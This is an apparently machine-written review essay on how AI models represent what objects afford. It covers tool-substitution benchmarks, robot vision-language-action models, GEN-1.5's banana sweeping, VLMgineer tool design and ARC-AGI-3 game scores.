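Improvising a tool often depends on one part of an object. A key can cut the tape on a box because it has a serrated edge. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) compare earlier tests of creative tool use, several of which relied on text. PIQA and MacGyver give the model a single chance to answer and don't ask which part of an object to use. EscapeBench lets the model act step by step. CreativityBench asks which part to use, but only in text.

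They added pictures to 100 of the MacGyver problems, then told GPT-4.1-mini to list the available objects, their parts and their properties before answering. Its solutions accounted for more of the constraints but were only marginally more often correct. Listing the options had helped GPT-4o much more with Gjerde and colleagues' four named objects.

Qian and colleagues built their own benchmark, MM-CreativityBench, which has 333 tasks. In each task, the model starts with a picture of a whole scene, can ask for a closer view of any object or part, and finally names an object, a part and a way of using it. To create a task, they picked a part from a database, picked something the part could do, and then wrote a problem that required it. They also added objects that look suitable but lack some necessary property.

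GPT-5.4 chose the right object in 44 per cent of tasks, and the right object and part in 19 per cent. The best result without extra training was 24 per cent, from the openly available Qwen3-VL-32B. Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often find a relevant object but have trouble with fine detail. Their figures also suggest that GPT-5.4 stopped searching early, since it inspected fewer than two objects and fewer than two parts on average. When it chose the wrong part, it had inspected the right one only 6 per cent of the time.

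But looking at more parts did not solve the problem. Qwen3-VL-8B inspected about five objects and four parts per task and got the same 19 per cent. Success seems to depend on choosing which parts to inspect, and that already requires some idea of what a part could do.

Qian and colleagues improved this by first training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to imitate well-ordered searches. Using pairs of responses to the same situation, they then trained it to prefer the one based on visible evidence over the one that was fluent but wrong. Its score rose from 16 to 42 per cent, and its average number of steps fell from 19 to 6. The test used scenes, objects and parts that did not appear in the training tasks.

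The 868 training tasks probably taught the small model mainly how to search, and perhaps what sort of answer the benchmark favours, since the same procedure produced the training and test tasks. They are unlikely to have taught it more about objects than GPT-5.4 had learned from a vast amount of data. This makes GPT-5.4's 19 per cent a poor measure of how much it knows about objects, although learning to search is still useful because a robot has to search too.

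The benchmark also accepts only one object and part per task. In one problem, the user needs something to stop a metal towel hook from denting a painted wall. The correct answer is the rubber pad on the end of a shower rod. An untrained model chose a towel, which Qian and colleagues reject because it could bunch up or slip. Many people would probably find a folded towel good enough. The main results include no score for people, so it is hard to know how often a sensible person would disagree with the answer key.

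### Seeing the tools or knowing what they do

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is *functional commonsense*, the ability to connect the tools in a scene with what a task requires. On this reading, the models recognize the tools well enough but lack the knowledge to choose among them. Ma and colleagues give three reasons for this conclusion, each weaker than it first appears.

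One is the drop from recognising tools to choosing them, from 58.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.0 per cent. But the two figures come from different scoring rules. Recognition uses the *F1 score*,

2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly listed + missed)

which gives credit for partial answers. If a scene has nine tools and a model lists eight, of which five are right, it scores 10/(10 + 3 + 4), or about 59 per cent. The score for choosing tools gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. When Ma and colleagues used F1 for both tests, four of the 13 models did better at choosing than at recognising, and the rest did about as well or worse. That is a much less dramatic gap.

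Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects in pictures, located 70.5 per cent of the tools, while Gemini listed about 57 per cent. Ma and colleagues infer that the pictures contain enough visual evidence and that perception is not what limits the models. However, the detector was given the names of the tools in the scene and only had to locate them, while Gemini had to name the tools from an unlabelled picture. The comparison shows that many of the tools Gemini missed were visible, but not that Gemini had recognised them.

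The researchers examined 100 of Gemini's failures by hand. Gemini had listed 41.3 per cent of the tools it wrongly left out in the recognition test. These omissions are the best evidence for missing functional knowledge, because Gemini had named the tools and still did not use them. Another 36.7 per cent were clearly visible, but Gemini had not recognised them in either test, and the other 22 per cent were hidden or too small. Nearly three fifths of the omissions therefore involved tools that Gemini had not identified.

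Other results also suggest that vision is a large part of the problem. GPT-4o scored 85 per cent on Gjerde and colleagues' written questions about substitutes and 44 per cent on the improvised tools in PhysToolBench, while people did about equally well on both. The two sets of questions differ in more than format, but Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5's score on broken tools rose from 37 to 55 per cent when a detector cut out each object for the model to process separately. Many of GPT-5's errors evidently came from failing to detect a crack, not from lacking the knowledge that a cracked tool is useless.

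However, when Gjerde and colleagues replaced the words in their own questions with pictures, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell significantly. Crowded scenes with small details may be a bigger obstacle than pictures themselves. A cleaner experiment would give a model the same scene once as a picture and once as a written list of the objects and their condition. If the model still failed with the list, the cause would be its knowledge or planning.

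The use of generated images is a smaller problem than it might seem. Image generators produced about 90 per cent of the pictures in PhysToolBench and nearly all of those in the other two benchmarks, and they can make mistakes such as giving a wrench a jaw that no real wrench has. Ma and colleagues collected 201 web images to match tasks from their benchmark. Gemini's exact score was 19.4 per cent on these and 19.9 per cent on generated pictures, though its precision at listing tools was nine points lower on the web images. Ten people rated a sample of the PhysToolBench images for realism and gave it an average of 1.78 out of 2.

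More reasoning does not reliably make up for what a model fails to see. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 36 per cent of the broken-tool questions right whether or not the prompt told it to reason first. Its score rose to 46 per cent when the detector cropped the objects for it. Three Qwen models gained 7 to 11 points from reasoning alone, though they started from lower scores. Errors on broken tools therefore seem to come partly from misreading the picture and partly from reasoning too little about it.

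OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best models could probably now score well above the results on the three tool benchmarks. However, the gap may not have closed for broken tools or specialist trades.

### Bodies that aren't human

Language and vision-language models have learned most of what they represent about objects from text and pictures made by and about people. A model may therefore predict well what a person could do with a brick but be less able to predict what a wheeled, cylindrical robot could do with one. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

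The researchers imagined six versions of a small cylindrical robot, 30 centimetres across and 50 high, each with one ability, such as scooping, pushing or cutting. A model received a frame of video and a few sentences about the robot, for example that it could scoop up objects lighter than a kilogram and no wider than 30 centimetres. It then listed the objects in view and what the robot could do with them. The researchers compared these lists with human labels for 100 kinds of object, 86 of them in artificial images or video. Yaseen and colleagues did something similar with 21 numbers describing a robot arm, but here the description was in ordinary English and the models had no special training.

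Gemini did best with the six robots, with an average F1 score of 0.50. Most errors were omissions. If a robot can push ten objects and a model lists five of them, the model makes no false claims but scores 10/(10 + 0 + 5), or 0.67. A cautious model is fairly safe to put in charge of a robot, but it will miss many of the things the robot could do. The models were most cautious about unusual uses of tools.

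The humanoid robot was meant to be the easy comparison, but Claude scored 0.53 on it, GPT-5 scored 0.51 and Gemini scored 0.36. The scores were low partly because the prompt said only that the robot had the same capabilities as a human, while the scoring counted only pushing, picking up and lifting. A model that said the robot could throw the tennis ball or squeeze the stuffed toy was right about the affordance but received no credit. The cylindrical robots were described more narrowly, which kept the answers closer to the scored actions, and results for pushing improved.

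The clearest mistakes concerned a robot that could lift objects only by getting underneath them. The robot is half a metre tall, so it cannot lift anything on the floor, but GPT-5 and Claude listed objects on the ground as liftable. Getting this right requires comparing the object's position with the robot's height instead of with the reach of a person's arms. Warren's climbers easily made the same sort of judgement about stairs. However, only one kind of object in the dataset was liftable by this robot, and it appeared 11 times, so the robot's scores are not very reliable.

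The cutting robot could cut paper, plastic or wood, but the models also proposed that it cut golf balls, screwdrivers and paint pots, which Jones and colleagues suggest may show a poor understanding of materials. Some of these errors are arguable, since many screwdrivers have plastic handles and some paint pots are entirely plastic. Neither would be sensible to cut, but the prompt did not include the robot's goal. When the researchers added a very simple task description in a preliminary trial on the real video, average scores for the six robots rose by 0.03 to 0.1. The models took three to ten seconds to answer each request, which would be too slow for a robot that had to react as it moved.

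## Affordances in models that control robots

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, so it needs at least an implicit representation of what objects afford. An affordance map can mark the handle of a knife, and a language model can describe what the knife is for, but neither outputs movements. Researchers differ on whether a VLA should identify affordances in a separate step or learn what it needs from examples of movement.

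### From picture to movement

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) have two parts. One is a vision-language model already trained on many images and texts. It cuts each camera image into patches, turns every patch and every word of the instruction into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through layers that update each list using the others. The patches that show a mug therefore end up with different numbers when the instruction is to hang up the mug than when it is about the spoon beside it.

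The other part, the *action head*, combines these lists with the current positions of the robot's joints and produces a short sequence of movements, typically eight steps with seven numbers per step for the arm and gripper. The robot carries out the movements and looks again.

There are often several good ways to do a job, such as reaching round a vase to the left or to the right, and a network that learned to predict their average would hit the vase. Many action heads therefore start from random numbers and correct them in stages. In training, a program mixes a movement *A* from a human demonstration with random noise ε:

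*A*(τ) = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement), and the network learns to predict *A* − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the right and the noise is −1, the direction is 2 − (−1) = 3. The program starts at −1 and takes four steps of 0.75, reaching −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and finally 2. A different random start might lead to a different but equally good movement.

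This training does not label the handles of objects. The network may still learn to pick up pans by the handle, because the people who gave the demonstrations did. But Kong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AffordVLA*, describe a robot that recognises a skillet and may still grab it by the body. They think this happens because the vision-language part learned to recognise whole objects, so its attention spreads over the skillet and even the background.

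### Building the affordance in

Three groups published VLAs with an affordance step in 2026, under nearly identical names.

*Afford-VLA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the network four extra lists of numbers for each camera, alongside those for the patches and words. These lists gather information as they pass through the layers, and a small decoder then uses them to score each of the image's 256 patches by how much it matters to the task. The program averages the visual features of the 16 highest-scoring patches and passes the result to the action head along with its other inputs. If the job is to take a fork out of a bowl, the action head receives the whole scene plus a summary of the part of the fork to hold.

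Training this is awkward because each patch is either among the best 16 or not. A slight change in a patch's score usually leaves the selection as it was, so a failed grasp doesn't show which scores to change. Wang and colleagues keep the hard choice when the model runs but treat it as a smooth one when they calculate the corrections, so errors in movement can improve the map. This seems to matter a good deal. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm, the model succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time with the full design, 95.4 per cent with no affordance step, and 91.3 per cent when the mask could not learn from the movements.

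The two-point gain is small, but it cuts failures from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent, and a benchmark this close to solved leaves little room for a larger one. Wang and colleagues also report a score of 78.1 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera angle, wording and other details of the same tasks. They give no score on LIBERO-Plus for their model without the affordance step, so it isn't clear how much the step contributes to that result.

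In *AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026), a network predicts three things before the robot moves: what the target object looks like on its own, a map of where to touch it, and its 3D shape and position. The action head uses all three. The network first learned to make these predictions from 8.8 million examples, mostly ordinary pictures in which people had marked objects or points. It was then trained on simulated robot data to make them together with movements.

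Yu and colleagues started from a VLA called Pi0. The gain over Pi0 was small on LIBERO, from 94.4 to 95.8 per cent, but large on LIBERO-Plus, from 45.5 to 62.9 per cent. Some of the LIBERO-Plus gain comes from the extra robot data, which they credit for most of the improvement on new camera angles and robot starting positions. A fairer comparison is with a Pi0 trained on the same robot data without the affordance predictions, which scored 92.4 per cent on LIBERO. On CALVIN, a test in which the robot gets up to five instructions in a row, that version completed 3.93 on average, against 4.33 for the full model and 3.84 for the original Pi0. They don't report this comparison for LIBERO-Plus or for real robots.

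In 15 attempts each on a real toaster, AffordanceVLA pressed the button 13 times and Pi0 four times. When Pi0 failed, it usually closed its gripper at the button as if picking something up. Both models had the same view and instruction, so Pi0 seems to have been influenced less by the instruction than by the movement it had practised most. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that training on movement alone gradually weakens a model's understanding of language, and that predicting affordances protects that understanding.

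Kong and colleagues use affordances to train the VLA, but the VLA does not predict them at run time. During training, a vision-language model reads an instruction such as "hammer the nail with the hammer" and names the relevant part, perhaps "hammer handle". An image model then produces features that emphasise that part, and the VLA learns to make its own features at one middle layer point in the same direction. The robot doesn't use these two extra models at run time, so it still makes about 12 decisions a second.

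AffordVLA is the hardest of the three designs to inspect because its knowledge of affordances is entirely implicit, whereas a person can look at the map that Afford-VLA or AffordanceVLA produces while the robot works. But when Kong and colleagues tested an explicit alternative by giving a standard VLA the teacher's map as an extra picture, the modified model did worse than the standard one on most of eight real tasks and ran at less than half the speed. The network's earlier training had included no such pictures, which probably explains the worse results on the tasks.

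AffordVLA scored 61.2 per cent in tidy scenes and 28.8 per cent in cluttered ones on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The best rival scored 10.2 per cent in the cluttered scenes. But Kong and colleagues built AffordVLA on Pi0.5, a newer VLA, and the rivals in that comparison included the older Pi0, not Pi0.5. Without the teacher, their model did worse across the tasks and needed about 5,200 more training steps, out of 30,000, to reach an average success rate of 45 per cent.

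| Design | What it learns to produce | How this reaches the movements | Same model without it, and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afford-VLA | A map of the parts that matter | Features of the 16 best patches go to the action head | 95.4 and 97.4% on LIBERO |
| AffordanceVLA | The object, where to touch it, and its 3D shape | The action head draws on all three | 92.4 and 95.8% on LIBERO, with the same robot data |
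| AffordVLA | Internal features like a teacher's | Through the shared network, with nothing extra at run time | About 5,200 fewer training steps to reach 45% on RoboTwin |

So an affordance step helps if the model learns it together with the movements, but it is much less clear whether the step is necessary. Yu and colleagues list Pi0.5 at 84.2 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, well ahead of their own model, and it produces no affordance map. It did learn to predict some intermediate things in training, such as boxes around objects, so it is not a pure example of a model trained without intermediate steps. The groups' scores are also hard to compare with much confidence. Both tested Pi0 on LIBERO-Plus, and on images with added visual noise it got 16 per cent in Yu and colleagues' table and 79 per cent in Wang and colleagues' table.

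### A model with nothing built in

The company Generalist AI has gone furthest in the other direction, building a model with no affordance map, no teacher, and no part designed specifically to handle objects. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes the model, which trained for over eight months on recordings of physical work in homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere. Generalist reports that its predecessor, GEN-1, trained on more than half a million hours of such data, none of it from robots. GEN-1.5 takes in the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings and outputs movements 100 times a second.

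Its most surprising ability is learning from one example. A person does a task once, usually with a pair of handheld grippers, and the 3- to 12-second recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The model then attempts the task without further training. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time. When Generalist instead trained it for ten steps on five minutes of demonstrations per task, or about 50 examples, the rate rose to 83 per cent. Those ten steps changed the network's connection strengths by less than 0.15 per cent, which suggests that it already had most of the skill and that the training only had to select which skill to use.

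Generalist's training tasks for its Gen1.5 model included sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. The five minutes of demonstrations included no other tool. The researchers then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot used it to sweep the block into the bowl. Given a dustpan, the robot got the block onto the pan, lifted the pan and tipped the block into the bowl. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), adds that the robot laid the banana sideways against the table to sweep and, in the dustpan clip, used its other hand to push the block onto the pan.

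The model had trained on the brush, so these are not one-shot results, and Generalist gives no success rates for them. It shows them as clips, along with others in which the robot moves a sheet of paper off the bowl, or uses two hands on a jar lid after seeing it done with one. It also shows clips, again without rates, of the model chaining two separate demonstrations and copying a task from a simulated robot or a person's bare hands. A clip shows that the robot can do something, but not how often it succeeds. If the robot succeeded with the banana only one time in twenty, a team that tried it twenty times would still have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one good clip. Nothing suggests that the true rate is so low, but nobody outside the company could tell.

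### What the banana shows

If GEN-1.5 really did improvise, sweeping with a banana is tool substitution, and a more physical case of it than any quiz about saucepans and hammers. Bananas are not for sweeping, so the behaviour can't come from the usual way of handling one. One reading is that the model internally represents what the tool must do: touch the table, reach across the width of the block and push without bending. It would then use the banana because the banana can meet those conditions, and hold it side-on because that position meets them.

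A more mundane explanation is that the model learned to sweep and repeated the movement. It had practised picking up a longish object and dragging it towards a bowl. Given a banana in the same place, it did much the same, correcting its aim from the camera, and the banana happened to be stiff enough. On this account, the model represents a movement and roughly what sort of object goes with it. Robots do fall back on familiar movements, as Pi0 did at the toaster. If this explanation is right, the same habit led to failure at the toaster and success with the banana, although the two would look quite different on video.

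The dustpan clip is harder to explain this way, because the robot switched from sweeping to scooping. Generalist says that, to the best of its knowledge, the training data contain no dustpan used like that, and it looked for the nearest examples among 1.9 million scenes. But it searched by language, which would find scenes with similar descriptions more readily than scenes with similar movements. Tipping chopped onions from a board into a pan, for example, is nearly the same motion but would be described very differently. Dustpans are also made for collecting things and tipping them out, so the model may have learned their normal function from people using them, in which case only the banana example would involve improvisation.

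A test that distinguishes these interpretations would need objects whose appearance does not match their usefulness. The robot should have to choose among them, with no brush available.

| On the table | If the model represents what the tool must do | If it reuses a familiar movement |
|---|---|---|
| A stiff ruler and a strip of cloth of the same size | Takes the ruler | Takes either, and sweeps the same way with both |
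| A small rake with gaps wider than the block, and a wooden spoon | Takes the spoon, or turns the rake round | Takes the rake, which looks more like a brush, and the block slips through |
| A banana, with the block in a slot too narrow for it | Looks for something thinner, or uses a fingertip | Sweeps across the top of the slot |

Each arrangement would need perhaps twenty attempts, with the failures published, and a baseline in which the arm plays back a recorded brush movement with a banana in its gripper, adjusted only for the block's position. If the baseline got the block into the bowl nearly as often as GEN-1.5 did, the banana clip would be weak evidence of anything beyond a good sweeping motion. The robot should be allowed to handle the objects first, because it can't always tell by sight that something is limp.

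The result might well fall in between. A model with a very large stock of movements, each tied to the shapes and stiffnesses that suit it, would pass some of these tests and fail others, and if the stock is large enough, having it differs little from representing what a tool must do. Generalist reports that improvisation gets stronger when the model has had fewer training steps on the new task. This is evidence that the behaviour comes from the months of earlier training and not from the brush demonstrations, but it fits both explanations, because the stock of movements would also come from that earlier training.

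### Language models at the controls

Chat models such as Claude and GPT know far more than a VLA about what things are for, but they did poorly when given direct control of a simulated robot arm in *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026). Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic had models from several companies attempt household tasks adapted from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received pictures of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors. The models finished between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the tasks.

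The newer models usually got the arm to the right object but then failed while lining up the gripper or grasping. Not knowing what a plate or a stove is for can hardly explain the models' failures. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made almost no difference, but a small cursor helped. The model could place it on the gripper camera's picture to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview's score on a set of ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. So much of what the models lacked was fairly simple spatial information. SayCan avoided needing this information in 2022 by letting its language model choose only among skills the robot already had.

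Berman and colleagues also tried a division of labour closer to SayCan's. A VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept it, change it or replace it. Every language model did far better than it had alone but worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overrode good suggestions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed, the strongest language models did slightly better than MolmoAct, though the size of the gain is uncertain with only 36 attempts per model. Stronger chat models have come out since July, so the scores have probably risen.

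Several of the failures concerned the robot's own body. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a real four-legged robot down a corridor, with a green crosshair in the middle of its camera view. The model noted that a small bin ahead was to the left of the crosshair and concluded that it was out of the way. It had not allowed for the robot's width, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it along with one leg for a couple of metres. The people in Warren and Whang's experiment, who turned their shoulders for narrow gaps, allowed for their own width without thinking. Anthropic's test suite includes a version of that experiment, an obstacle course of walls with gaps of different widths, which checks whether the model takes the robot's dimensions into account.

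The results also varied greatly with the type of body. Some models could write a program that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, the full length of the test, but none got a humanoid up off the floor.

### The same cue, a different body

The three affordance-based VLAs are least convincing in how they handle differences between robots' bodies. In the designs by Wang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, the robot's joint positions go straight to the action head and aren't used to predict the affordance. The network predicts where to touch the skillet from the picture and the instruction alone. Training on one robot's movements can shift the affordance map towards what suits that robot, and in Afford-VLA it does so by design. But the model cannot produce a different map for a narrower gripper, whereas the gripper network of Yaseen and colleagues can at least attempt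 this using its 21 numbers.

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) uses *embodiment gap* to mean the gap between what robots can share, such as models and data, and the movements of one particular robot. Affordance cues are far from enough to close it because they don't specify how that robot should approach the object and keep hold of it. Even an instruction that looks purely physical, such as moving the gripper forward a centimetre, can make one robot press hard and another barely touch the object, because their controllers and fingertips differ. Giving the model information about the robot's joints helps with arms of different lengths, but doesn't show how much a rubber fingertip will slip on a wet glass.

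Some skills carry over from one robot to another. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Parada (2025) reported that tasks Google DeepMind's model had practised only on a two-armed research robot also worked on a humanoid and on a different pair of arms, and vice versa, though the announcement gives no success rates. Generalist narrows the gap between demonstrator and robot before training begins. Many of its human demonstrators hold a pair of grippers, so the recordings show what two gripping fingers, rather than five, can do with a zip or a jar. GEN-1 still needed about an hour of robot data for each result, and had to learn both the robot's body and the task in that time.

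A success rate doesn't include that hour, or any of the other work needed to make a model run on a new machine. Domae and colleagues want researchers to report that work, including how much new data they collected, how often they readjusted the cameras, and how often somebody had to stop the robot. They sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the stage where most of the remaining work lies on a new robot. The first stage is connecting a plan to the robot's skills, and the last is stopping safely and recovering from a mistake. They placed none of the 21 at the last stage, but that doesn't mean recovery is solved. They think the field has hardly begun to treat it as a research target, although a robot that can lift a full pan by the handle also needs to respond sensibly when the handle starts to slip.

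## What representing function adds to intelligent behaviour

A robot could probably get through much of an ordinary day by recognising categories. Most things that look like chairs hold people up, so a robot that has seen enough of them seldom needs to reason about legs and seats. Ho still thinks function is more basic than category, because an agent ultimately classifies an object to find out what the object can do for the agent.

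This claim is too strong for classification in general. A birdwatcher trying to tell whether a small brown bird is a chiffchaff or a willow warbler has no use in mind for the bird. The claim is more plausible for a robot with jobs to do, where the argument depends on how often an object's name or appearance misleads the robot.

### When looks and names mislead

People can sit on kitchen chairs, Balans chairs, tables, stones and boxes. A network that recognises seats by appearance must have seen something like each of these, whereas a definition of what a seat does for a sitter covers them all. GRUFF accepted an overturned waste bin as a seat although nobody had described bins to it, and the nut-cracking system from Los Angeles could choose the best stone after one video. With enough data, an appearance-based network might catch up, since people photograph one another sitting on rocks. The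 main advantage of representing function is therefore that it requires fewer examples, and this advantage should be largest for shapes that are rare in the training data.

Names are less helpful for tool substitution. Knowing what a saucepan is for doesn't help anyone drive a nail with it, and may get in the way, as it did for those of Duncker's participants who were given full boxes. Knowing how a hammer works is more useful. It has a hard face, some weight behind it and a handle to swing it by, and a person can look for those properties in other things. Knowledge of functioning and affordance therefore matters more here than knowledge of function. The evidence comes mostly from quizzes, in which language models chose better substitutes after evaluating each object, and guessed hidden objects' uses better when given written rules. GEN-1.5's banana may also be a case of substitution, and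 nobody gave that model any rules.

Affordances also make planning cheaper, as Khetarpal and colleagues showed, because a planner that knows what won't work can skip it.

### Inventing a tool

Invention is the last of Ho's four tests, and the one the older systems hardly attempted. *VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Pennsylvania that designs tools for a robot arm and the movements for using them.

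Suppose a robot arm has to gather some loose balls. A vision-language model receives a picture of the simulated scene, a description of the task and the program code that defines the scene. It then designs several tools, describing each in short code that lists simple solid parts and how they join to the end of the arm. For every tool it also writes several movement plans, each a list of positions for the end of the arm. Each position has six numbers for where it is and which way it points, and a seventh for whether the gripper is open.

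A simulator runs every pair of tool and plan, and a formula written for that task scores each result from 0 to 1. The program shows the model the best pairs and asks for new ones. Each new design must either change one thing about an old design or combine two old designs. After several rounds, the system keeps the pair with the highest score.

Designing the tool and the movement together seems sensible, because a hook is useless to an arm that only pushes. It also lets a good shape make up for crude control. For a task like ice hockey, the system produced a long bent blade, so the arm needed only a small movement in one direction to score.

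Gao and colleagues tested the system on 12 simulated tasks, most of which the arm failed with its ordinary two-fingered gripper. One of them took its inspiration from New Caledonian crows, which use tools to get things out of narrow spaces. They made two comparisons with human designs:

- **Tools that people described.** A robotics student, a language-model student and an undergraduate with no research experience each had five minutes per task to describe a tool and how to use it. The same model turned each description into five tools with ten movement plans apiece, and the best pair counted. VLMgineer scored 64.7 per cent better on average.
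- **Tools that people had already made.** Four of the tasks came from an existing benchmark that supplies ordinary tools, such as a stick and a spatula. VLMgineer scored 24.3 per cent better on average.

In the task with the balls, the gains came from shaping the tool to hold them. The balls rolled off the sides of the benchmark's spatula. VLMgineer's first design was a scoop, but the balls bounced out of the top, so later rounds added guard rails.

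Neither comparison is quite fair to the people. The three students described a tool once and never saw it tried, while VLMgineer got scores back and revised its designs. The benchmark's tools were meant for similar but different tasks, and Gao and colleagues point out that they are common tools, not optimised for these tasks. A better test would let a larger group of people watch the simulator and revise their designs for as many rounds as the system did. The results are fairly clear evidence that the system designs tools that work in simulation, but weak evidence that it designs better tools than people do.

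The researchers supplied the function in the formulas that scored each task, and the model proposed shapes to serve it, as an engineer normally would for a client. The model contributed some knowledge of which shapes suit which jobs, since it proposed a scoop before it had any feedback. But none of the main comparisons starts from random shapes in the same simulator, so it's hard to say how much searching that knowledge saved.

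The tools in the 2025 tests existed only in simulation and had simple shapes and limited material properties. A year later, Penn Today's *Helping robotic arms solve problems using tools* reported that the team could make some of the designs, for example by 3D printing, and try them in the real world.

### Foreseeing harm

Gibson's cliff edge affords injury, and an agent that learned this by trial could be badly damaged. Learning from effects is slow even when the harm is mild. A robot that drops one glass in a hundred would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one drop, whereas an agent that represents why glasses fall and break can handle the first glass carefully.

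*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) uses the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" to make a similar point. To follow the request, a robot has to predict how different ways of handling the cup would affect it. It also helps to predict how the owner would feel if the cup broke, which no measurement of the cup would reveal.

The need to foresee harm supports representing affordances more than functions, since a system that stored only the purposes of objects would miss most of the ways they can hurt someone. Foreseeing harm seems the most obvious reason for wanting this knowledge, but it has the least experimental support, because most benchmarks for robots and tools measure whether the task was completed and not whether anything else was damaged.

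### Games without instructions

In all of these cases somebody could have told the system what the objects do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 small computer games that removes this help. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. There are no instructions and no stated goal. The designers also avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go", so the player can't rely on knowing what such objects usually do.

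Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The score compares the number of moves a player makes on each level with the number that people needed on their first try. Time spent thinking does not lower the score, but trying every key on every object does, because it uses many moves. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the best AI models scored under 1 per cent.

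ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* goes through 160 recordings of two models that scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written solution to the game, and a person checked the findings. (GPT-5.5 didn't show its reasoning in the scored runs, so its recordings come from a separate setup.)

The models often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, because of a local resemblance, and then used their moves to test the wrong affordances. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. This closely resembles functional fixedness, except that the models fixed on a use the objects never had.

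The most common failure was to find an affordance but miss its function, in Cummins's sense. In a game called cd82, the player has to copy a pattern by turning a container and dipping it in paint, and the direction the container faces determines which side gets painted. Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never worked out that the point of turning the container was to choose which side to paint.

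A model could also solve a level without understanding it. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while acting on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, and the run failed.

Scores then rose very quickly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report the scores for March and for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and ARC Prize reports the next two in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

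| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70 | 100 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported, but it needed the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had passed the first level of the paint game in the standard setup,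 but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with its reasoning preserved.

Much of the improvement came from remembering, but the successful systems also tended to write down what things do. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 had translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

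Zeng and colleagues made models do this deliberately. Their software has a model decide which cells make up objects and which properties matter, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against the moves so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games with this software and 13 per cent without it. The software reran low-scoring games with more reasoning and kept the better score, which inflates the result, though a second try can hardly explain an 82-point gap. It also keeps a record of past moves, so better memory may account for some of the gain.

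*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller, openly available model that scored 76 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. The model tested guesses with short sequences of moves and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and rejected. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices and warns against singling one out.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing advocate of explicit symbolic models, regards Astra's rules as a vindication, but thinks the important unknown is how robust the ability is outside such puzzles. That worry is fair, especially for objects. The games' rules never vary by chance, their goals are fixed, the player acts only by pressing a few keys, and no object is slippery or too heavy to lift. The games are good evidence that finding out what things do, and writing it down, helps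 an agent in an unfamiliar world, but they don't test whether the agent can judge what a wet glass affords a rubber gripper.

### Brooks and the case against models

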